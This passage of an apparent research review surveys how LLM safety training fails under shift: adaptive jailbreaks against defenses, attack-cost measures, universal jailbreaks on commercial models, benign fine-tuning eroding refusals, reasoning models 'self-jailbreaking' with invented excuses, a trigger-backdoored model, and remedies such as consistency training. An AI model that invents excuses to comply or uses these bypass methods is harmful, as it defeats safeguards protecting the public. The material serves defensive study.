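Jia and colleagues (2026) and Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) also found that training against pixel changes gave no benefit on natural or naturalistic shifts. For language models, most of the evidence comes from small models. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with up to 2.7 billion parameters to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. Training on a related dataset first made the models easier to fool with word substitutions in 25 of 30 comparisons. In 18 of those 25, accuracy on unaltered text also rose, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have seen an improvement.

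### The Purple Problem

An attack on a safeguard can succeed because the developers defined harmful output badly or because the model does not follow a good definition. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) isolates the second cause by defining an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". Because this definition is unambiguous, any successful attack must be a failure to enforce it.

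The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word, and tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Before any training against it, the models used the word in 85% to 89% of their answers. The researchers then fine-tuned them with direct preference optimization on about 2,800 of the questions, and tried adding other defenses. They attacked each version with full access to the model's weights and knowledge of how the defense worked. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the three models, in percent:

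| Defense | Ordinary questions | Attacks on the fine-tuned model | Attacks adapted to the added defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0 | 96.5–100 | – |
| Further training on attacks | 0–0.7 | 0 | 91.3–100 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0 | 0–0.4 | 62.5–89.8 |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 0 | 0–100 | 93.3–100 |
| Filtering out unnatural text | 0 | 0 | 75.8–100 |

Unlike a natural distribution shift, an attacker can adapt to a defense. Three of the four added defenses looked almost perfect until the researchers adapted their attacks. Training the model on attacks gave complete protection against new attacks of the same kind that had been designed for the earlier version, but almost none once the researchers searched for attacks against the retrained version.

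The results only partly support Raghunathan's thesis. As she would predict, fine-tuning that worked perfectly on familiar questions failed on inputs unlike them, and a vague definition does not explain the failure. But adding more questions did not solve the problem, and neither did adding examples of attacks. Training on more varied attacks may help somewhat. In *CHASE* (2026), a model trained on one family of attacks resisted that family well but did much worse against other families, lowering their success rate by 28.6% on average. The same training with a set of attacks found by reinforcement learning lowered that rate by 43.2%.

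One defense did solve the Purple Problem by checking each finished answer for the word "purple" and withholding any answer that contained it. This filter tests for exactly what the problem defines as unsafe, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the prompt. For real harms, the success of such a filter depends on how well the harm is defined. If the aim had been to keep the color itself secret, for example, the filter would have let through "the color between red and blue."

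Kim and colleagues found that existing safety benchmarks could not detect such flaws. On a test of toxic output, between 32% and 92% of answers from five models counted as toxic. Filtering the answers with the benchmark's own definition brought these rates to zero without lowering scores on the SQuAD reading test. A perfect score therefore proved only that the filter and the benchmark agreed. HarmBench's harm classifier, used as a filter instead, rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to SQuAD's harmless questions. Finding out whether today's misuse classifiers do better requires testing them on new data.

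The three models date from 2023, and people who attack a commercial chatbot usually cannot see its weights. Still, attacks adapted to the defense being tested have defeated many published defenses, including twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, *Risk Under Pressure*, 2026).

### Raising the attacker's cost

Even the failed defenses made the purple models harder to attack. For one of them, the automated search took about 100 steps before any training, 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after further training on attacks. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. They try to make it greater than the result is worth to the attacker, and don't expect to make it infinite.

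The simplest measure divides the average amount spent per attempt, *b̄*, by the attack success rate:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\bar b}{\text{attack success rate}}.$$

*TRACE* (2026) rates a defense by how many times it multiplies the effort a successful attack takes, compared with the undefended model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives less credit to successes that took more queries. The effort also depends on which formats the attacker chooses. Against the filter described above, an attacker who picks formats in the same proportions as the test set needs about 63 tries per success, while one who uses only the rare format needs fewer than two.

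Ehghaghi and colleagues measured cost in computation, counting the arithmetic operations needed to run the models involved in an attack. They allowed up to ten attack steps on each of 200 harmful requests and recorded how much computation it took, on average, before at least half had succeeded. They compared fixed templates, prompts that another model repeatedly rewrites, and a search that uses the target model's gradients. The figures below are in trillions of operations per request:

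| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, pretraining only | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| after preference tuning | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| after reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Every attack succeeded on every request to the pretrained Tulu model, so success rate could not distinguish the attacks, but the gradient-based search needed over six times as much computation as the templates. The training stages after supervised fine-tuning reduced the computation needed to attack Tulu, so the finished model was less secure than the supervised fine-tuned version.

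Safety training for Qwen3 made the first two kinds of attack require more effort, but it raised the gradient-based search's success rate after ten steps from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this increase to a mismatch with the training data, which consisted of natural-language attacks. The effort required for template attacks on this model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, from lowest for cybercrime to highest for harassment. They suggest that uneven coverage in the safety data explains this variation, which fits the idea that safeguards are weakest where they have the least training data.

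Computation is an imperfect measure of resistance to attack. The gradient-based search needed 20 times as much computation for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as for one with 0.5 billion. But running the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation, so most of the increase may have nothing to do with safety. The gradient-based attacks were also quick, taking 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for all 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. The study did not include closed frontier models or attacks adapted to a particular defense.

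According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a government expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading commercial model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. With another model, released six months later, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute still found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's testers had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The two longer attempts involved different kinds of misuse, so comparing them doesn't show whether safeguards had improved in the meantime.

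In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues measured the cost of finding such attacks. They tested random combinations of known techniques and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding a universal combination cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not test attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so finding none is evidence only that these two models resist common attacks.

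Random search probably also overstates the effort a skilled attacker would need. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok and 18 against Gemini. Of 500 combinations that experts chose, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. An expert could expect to find a universal combination for either model within two or three tries, though acquiring the expertise also takes resources.

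Making a model slow and expensive to attack protects less when attackers can share their work. Someone who spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak can use it for thousands of requests or publish it, so the effort per request soon becomes negligible unless the developer discovers and blocks the jailbreak. Timm and colleagues point out that attackers can also switch models. Stronger safeguards on Claude do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok for $58. For any harmful task that several models can perform, the relevant measure is the time and money needed to break the least protected one.

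Safeguards matter most when only a few well-protected models have a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute argues that they can then create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about the ability but malicious users can't yet easily exploit it. Governments and companies could use that time to prepare, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities. The buffer ends once someone releases a model with the same ability and downloadable weights, because users can remove its trained refusals with little effort and its developers cannot patch downloaded copies.

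## Does fine-tuning for ordinary tasks weaken safeguards?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when nobody intends this. The data for an ordinary task contain no harmful requests, so a model that refuses them and a model that answers everything can have the same training loss. Harmful requests are outside the fine-tuning distribution, and refusals can decline much as CLIP's accuracy on sketches did. Several remedies for lost robustness also protect refusals, though some of the most effective make the model refuse many more harmless requests.

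### From chatbots to reasoning models

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness on a five-point scale. With fine-tuning, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Both models became more vulnerable to requests about malware and fraud than to most others, perhaps because their safety data covered those subjects less well.

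Newer models have the same weakness, but the effect depends on the fine-tuning data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. In seven of the models, fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 training runs, with a median rise of 22 points. Medical exam questions never had this effect, and GSM8K, a set of math problems, had it in only one model. Training the whole network did more damage. In two models, it raised the attack success rate to between 41% and 84%, compared with 23% to 59% for LoRA on the same data.

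*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, including in Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusals barely changed in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Different training settings may explain the discrepancy. Chance also contributes, since repeating a run with the same model and data but a different random seed changed the attack success rate by up to 26 points.

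Models trained to reason before answering show some of the largest safety losses. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Developers had trained the reasoning models on mathematics, science or programming problems, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, used here without jailbreaks, attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and came from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Phi. One, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples. The threshold for a successful attack was 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, so the rates include answers much less harmful than the worst.

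The reasoning models could still identify the requests as harmful. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. In their reasoning, the models often wrote that a request was illegal and then supplied an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. For example, a model might attribute a request about stealing credit card data to a security professional testing a shop's defenses. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking. They found none of the common phrases of this kind in s1.1's training data, so the model did not simply copy them.

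To look for a mechanism, the researchers identified two directions in the activations of the model s1.1 was trained from, one associated with complying and the other with perceiving harm. Reasoning training had moved s1.1's activations toward compliance even before it began to write. In 102 hand-checked cases, a sentence containing an invented excuse raised the compliance score by a further 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. Both changes were close to zero when the researchers made the model rewrite the sentence until it had no excuse. Pushing the activations back toward perceived harm brought back refusals. But only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks involved such an excuse, depending on the model, so the rest must have other causes.

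Yong and Bach then retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 with added examples that reason about a usage policy before refusing. Adding 50 of these to the original 1,000 training examples was enough to make the model refuse more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss in mathematics or science. Excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of its safe answers, but they no longer led to compliance. The two safety benchmarks used here do not measure whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

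### Harm detected but not refused

Models that answer without reasoning first also seem to keep the ability to detect harm. Cao and colleagues trained activation probes on the original chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. They measured how well each probe separated harmful from harmless requests by the distance between the average scores of the two groups, divided by their spread:

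$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

At the last token of the request, *d*′ stayed between 97% and 113% of its original value in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. It fell a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed markers that signal the start of the model's answer. The median there was 38% of the original value in the models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The scores for harmful requests had moved toward the scores for harmless ones, which had not changed.

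Even at this second position, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one at least 98% of the time. The fine-tuned models therefore behave somewhat like a classifier whose threshold has moved, letting through harmful requests that it can still distinguish from harmless ones. The evidence is less clear for unfamiliar requests. On prompts from other datasets, the probes were less accurate to begin with, and *d*′ at the end of the request fell to a median of 84% where refusals had weakened.

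Probes show what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by copying activations between a model and its fine-tuned version, and found that computation in the last layers controls whether the model refuses or complies. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples had raised attack success rates to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase then reduced the attack success rate by 50% without further training, as expected if safety training is shallow.

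If the model can still detect harm and only the step from detection to refusal has changed, a few examples should be enough to repair that step. Guo and colleagues also found this, which may be why fifty examples improved s1.1 so much.

### Safety examples in the style of the task

The most useful safety examples may be those that look like the task data. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) began *When Style Breaks Safety* by examining how the style of a request affects refusals. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed phrases such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful subject. Attacks succeeded more often with the phrase than without it in 32 of 36 chat models. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, the phrases that raised the success rate were also more common in the instruction data.

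In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, all asking for lists or all asking for poems. Attacks then succeeded more often for every style of harmful request, especially the style used in training. Mixing in instructions that specified no style reduced the effect. A model that sees many harmless requests for poems apparently becomes more likely to treat any request for a poem as harmless.

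Their remedy, SafeStyle, rewrites 50 safety examples in the style of the task data and adds them to the training set. The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with 10,000 task examples in each of six styles. For Llama, the attack success rate on requests in the training style changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Style of the task data | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | SafeStyle |
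|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style helped most with Shakespearean English, where it lowered attack success by a further 27 points, and made almost no difference for lists. SafeStyle did better than five other defenses in nearly every setting. One exception was Gemma trained on code, where a safety instruction in the prompt lowered attack success by 4.0 points, compared with 3.0 for SafeStyle.

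Xiao and colleagues also used two real instruction datasets with mixed styles. Training Llama on one of them, Dolly, raised its attack success rate by 41.6 points without safety examples. With ordinary safety examples, training instead lowered the rate by 3.7 points, and with SafeStyle it lowered the rate by 4.5. SafeStyle is therefore most valuable when the task data are uniform in style, as they might be for a company that wants a model to write only legal documents.

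This fits the view that refusals are most reliable on requests that resemble the safety examples. But the style of the task data is known in advance here, which makes the problem easier than preparing for whatever users might write. It is also uncertain how much SafeStyle reduces usefulness, which was measured by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions in the same style. With poems, SafeStyle barely lowered Llama's score. With legal documents, the improvement from fine-tuning shrank from 19.7 to 16.4 points. Ordinary instructions rarely sound dangerous, so this comparison would probably miss most over-refusal.

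### Borrowing from robust fine-tuning

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, as WiSE-FT does, can also help preserve refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) averaged safety-trained chat models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, programming or tool use. The averaged models often had attack success rates close to those of the originals, while doing at least as well on the task as the fine-tuned models. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting overfitting, helped only slightly. The researchers chose the mixing weight by task performance alone, so the method needs no safety data. They did not test jailbreaks or over-refusal.

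To preserve safeguards, the average has to include the safety-trained model. Developers average a fine-tuned CLIP model with its pretrained version because the pretrained version is more robust, but a pretrained language model has not yet learned to refuse. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged chat models with their pretrained versions, scores on a test of toxic output fell toward those of the pretrained models. The safety-trained model does not need equal weight, and *SafeMERGE* (2025), which averages only selected layers, got its best results when that model contributed 10% to 40%.

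Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared merging with other ways of preventing forgetting. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on mathematics or programming. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success | Programming accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 66.0 | 20.7 | 46.4 |
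| Merging, keeping the larger change to each weight | 22.8 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 9.3 |
| Penalty for changing weights important to safety | 23.8 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Penalty for changing activations on the task data | 20.4 | 2.7 | 18.9 | 4.3 |
| Matching the original outputs on safety prompts | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 | 0.5 |

This form of merging differs from a simple average, so its poor programming score is not direct evidence against the method Farn and colleagues used. Matching the original model's outputs on stored safety prompts worked best. It reduced attack success to 0.5% but lowered accuracy by two or three points.

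Penalizing changes from the original model had mixed results. In the table, protecting the weights judged important to safety did little to preserve safety after fine-tuning on mathematics, and it severely reduced programming accuracy. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that penalizing changes in the model's outputs lowered the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 only from 44.2% to 43.6%, while leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients lowered it to 18.3%. But selecting examples may not work in general, since Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen because their gradients conflicted little with safety did about as much damage as random ones.

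When a penalty limits drift from the original model, the choice of prompts used to measure that drift probably matters, because a model can lose its refusals while its outputs on mathematics problems stay the same. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore penalizes the KL divergence from the original model on safety prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues had used this divergence, measured on the new task, to predict forgetting.

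The same prompts can serve for training on written refusals or for matching the original model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two. They fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. To each task they added the same 500 safety examples. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. The results, in percent except for the code score, were:

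| Model and method | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 54.1 |
| Training on the safety examples | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Matching the original outputs | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 | 7.3 |
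| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 52.8 |
| Training on the safety examples | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 | 53.4 |
| Matching the original outputs | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 | 53.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 | 53.7 |

Both over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that sound harmful, so refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use. The code scores barely differ between methods, so a developer who looked only at them would not notice that Mistral had started refusing two thirds of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

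Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama more compliant in general. It complied with more harmful requests, but its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard also fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. Training on the safety examples made it less compliant. Matching the original outputs kept the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal near their starting values, which suits a model that was well balanced to begin with but is of little use for Mistral, which already complied with half of the harmful requests.

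Smaller or better balanced sets of safety examples may cause less over-refusal. Raising the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% lowered Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 points, but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points. SafeStyle's 50 examples made up only about 0.5% of its training data, compared with 9% here. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) suggests adding a few dozen refusals that the model wrote itself and measuring how much over-refusal they add.

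The over-refusal results of Alssum and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, although a tenth of the examples in their training sets were harmful. After mathematics training, the model that matched outputs on safety prompts refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, while the one with a penalty on activations refused 3.0%. The 3.0% figure needs confirmation because the main comparison reports identical attack success rates for the activation penalty on clean and contaminated data in all three tasks, which may be a copying error.

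Later training can erode safeguards even if developers prevented erosion earlier. In experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the attack success rate against Llama was 10.4% when ordinary fine-tuning on science questions came first, but averaged 47.7% when it came last. Developers therefore have to repeat their safety tests after every round of training. *Lost in Refusal* advises testing in every language the model will be used in, including those missing from the new training data.

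### Deliberate removal

All these remedies assume that the person training the model wants it to remain safe, but a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose them on customers, some of whom may upload harmful examples on purpose. Qi and colleagues found that 100 such examples raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful from 1.8% to 91.8%. Adding 100 safety examples reduced it to 23.0%. Output matching did better in experiments by Alssum and colleagues, keeping attack success below 5% even when 30% of the mathematics data were harmful. The penalty on activations failed once the harmful share reached 20%, when attack success rose to 55.6%.

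A customer who knows the defense can adapt to it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested two defenses, one that freezes layers important for refusal and one that repairs them afterward. Adaptive attacks reduced the refusal rate to zero under both. A customer can also hide the damage. Qi and colleagues trained a model to behave well unless a prompt contained a secret trigger. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it.

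These measures do not stop someone who holds the weights. They control the training, so they can leave out the safety examples and the penalty, and they can undo an averaged model's refusals by training it further. Protecting a downloadable model against misuse by its users would require refusals that survive training designed to remove them, which is much harder than preserving refusals while a model learns to write legal documents.

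## How can safety training be made to hold under shift?

SafeStyle showed that safety examples in the style of a known task protect a model well on that task, but developers can't write examples in every style that users might try. Several other methods target requests that nobody foresaw. Developers can train a model to treat a reworded request like the plain one, to reason from a written policy, or to produce incoherent text when its activations resemble those that precede harmful output. They can also change what the model learns in pretraining. The tests that went furthest beyond the training data mostly concern models that misbehave on their own initiative, not users who seek harmful help.

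### Consistency training

A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may comply when the same request is part of a story. Consistency training teaches the model to give the reworded request the same answer it gives the plain one. Rewording is a covariate shift, which means the input changes but the right answer doesn't, so the model can be trained on its original refusal instead of a newly written one.

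Let *x* be the plain request, *x̃* the reworded one and π₀ the model before training. The output-level version samples an answer *y* to the plain request and trains the model to give it to the reworded one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big].$$

The activation-level version ignores the answer and matches the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. With *h*<sub>t,l</sub> for the activations at token *t* and layer *l*, the loss is

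$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h^{\theta}_{t,l}(\tilde x)-h^{0}_{t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching more of them made training unstable.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested both versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. They put harmful requests from HarmBench into several kinds of jailbreak and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version but answered the other. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. Output-level training lowered the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a different set of harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. The averages over two safety tests and two over-refusal tests were:

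| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-level | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output-level | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The harmless requests in the test all look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. With only 191 of these requests, the margin of error is 6 to 9 points. Even so, output-level training clearly gained some of its safety by refusing more harmless requests, while activation-level training added almost no over-refusal. The researchers expect that mixing harmless requests that look harmful into the training data would solve the problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a larger share of such examples reduced over-refusal in Mistral but also let a few more attacks through.

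The weak result for activation-level training was surprising because matching activations can work well in principle. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, the researchers replaced a small model's activations on a prompt containing the user's opinion with those from a neutral version of the question. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Output-level training must work differently, since it moved the activations for the two prompts further apart.

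Consistency training also helps when the policy changes, because it uses answers sampled from the current model, which follow the policy that model learned most recently. Training on a stored set of refusals keeps reinforcing the old policy. However, fresh answers were not consistently better in quality. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave significantly better results on one of the over-refusal tests than training it on its own answers.

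Consistency training can only spread behavior the model already has. If a model complies with the plain request, the training teaches it to comply with every rewording too, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their pairs. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that such training can make existing misalignment worse. Consistency training would therefore do little for a model like Llama 3.3, which complied with some harmful requests even in plain English.

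*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) matches other internal quantities, such as how the model distributes its attention over the prompt. It also applies consistency training to attacks that exploit shallow safety alignment by supplying the beginning of the answer.

### Training on the model's own answers

Output-level consistency training is supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less when they learn from answers they generate during training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, applied the same idea to refusals. The model being trained answers the reworded request, and a frozen copy of the original model, given the plain request, scores each token of that answer. The loss is

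$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\sum_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\big].$$

One method trains the model to reduce the KL divergence between its answers and those of a frozen copy whose prompt contains only the plain request. Suppose the model begins to comply because the request is part of a novel. The frozen copy gives those words a low probability, so training makes them less likely. The model is thus corrected on the mistakes it actually makes.

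The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested them on 100 others. All the jailbreaks used role play or invented scenarios. The researchers then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests, and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. The results below are percentages. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, MATH-500 of mathematics problems, and IFEval of instructions about the form of an answer:

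| Model | Consistency training | Attack success, fixed jailbreaks | Attack success, adaptive attacker | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | Output-level | 0.0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | Output-level | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
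| | On-policy | 0.0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | Output-level | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | On-policy | 1.1 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

The two methods look almost equally good against the fixed jailbreaks, but the adaptive attacker exposed a difference between them in both Qwen models. A developer who tested only with fixed jailbreaks would have missed this difference. With 83 requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

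Output-level training gave GPT-OSS a perfect safety score, but the model could then solve only 6.8% of the mathematics problems, so the score mainly reflected its loss of ability. On-policy training did much less damage to this model, but "minimal" understates the damage to Qwen3 8B, which lost 19 points on science questions and 22 on mathematics.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of on-policy training, because Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the output-level version. High learning rates generally make forgetting worse, so the difference may account for part of the damage. On-policy training also took longer, at about 16 hours in total for the three models, compared with less than half an hour for the output-level version.

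### Teaching the policy itself

Refusal training usually leaves a model to work out the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment, the method that OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced for its reasoning models, teaches the text of the safety policy and how to apply it. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It puts the relevant part of the policy, *s*, into the prompt, and the model produces reasoning *c* that refers to the policy and then an answer *y*. A second model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it:

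$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{(c,y)\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s,x),\ \text{accepted}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning follows, and the second model scores the answers. As in consistency training, the model learns to respond to one prompt as it would to a more helpful one, but here the more helpful prompt contains the rule instead of a plainer request.

If this works, the model should handle a new kind of request as long as the policy covers it. OpenAI gives the example of an encoded question about how to take payments without being traced by the police. The o1 model decoded the question and went through the relevant policy in its reasoning, then refused. GPT-4 had often complied with encoded requests, which are the standard example of mismatched generalization.

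OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in many ways besides its safety training, including its ability to reason at length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of teaching it the safety policy.

Later work with open models suggests that learning to reason about a policy does not replace a model's earlier behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had stronger reasoning models write policy-based reasoning and trained six smaller models on it. The smaller models learned to reason the same way but still gave harmful answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had produced a harmful answer produced a safe one more than half the time.

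The harmful answers also looked more like the work of the original model. The researchers compared the activations *h* at the last token of each answer before and after safety training:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{h_{\text{trained}}\cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{original}}\rVert}.$$

Similarity was higher on average for harmful answers. Choosing the least similar of eight answers reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, compared with taking a single answer. It also lowered scores on mathematics by about 8% and on general knowledge by about 11%, and generating eight answers takes roughly eight times as much computation. The quality of the reasoning used for training affects ability even more. A 14-billion-parameter model lost about half of its performance on general tasks after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter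 model.

Models may also reason too little about safety when a request is complicated. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen3 1.7B, using harmful prompts at three levels of complexity. Attack success rose from 9% at the simplest level to 36% and then 58%. As complexity increased, the share of the model's reasoning that dealt with safety fell from 55% to 25% on prompts it refused, and from 27% to 6% on prompts it answered.

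They offer a simple model of why this matters. Suppose a prompt mixes one harmful concept *c*₀ with *k* harmless ones:

$$x=\frac{1}{k+1}(c_0+c_1+\dots+c_k).$$

As *k* grows, the harmful concept makes up less of the prompt. Under the proof's assumptions, the number of safety statements needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to *k*. The measurements don't test this directly, because they measure the share of safety reasoning rather than its amount. A model that is already going to refuse may also write more about safety for that reason.

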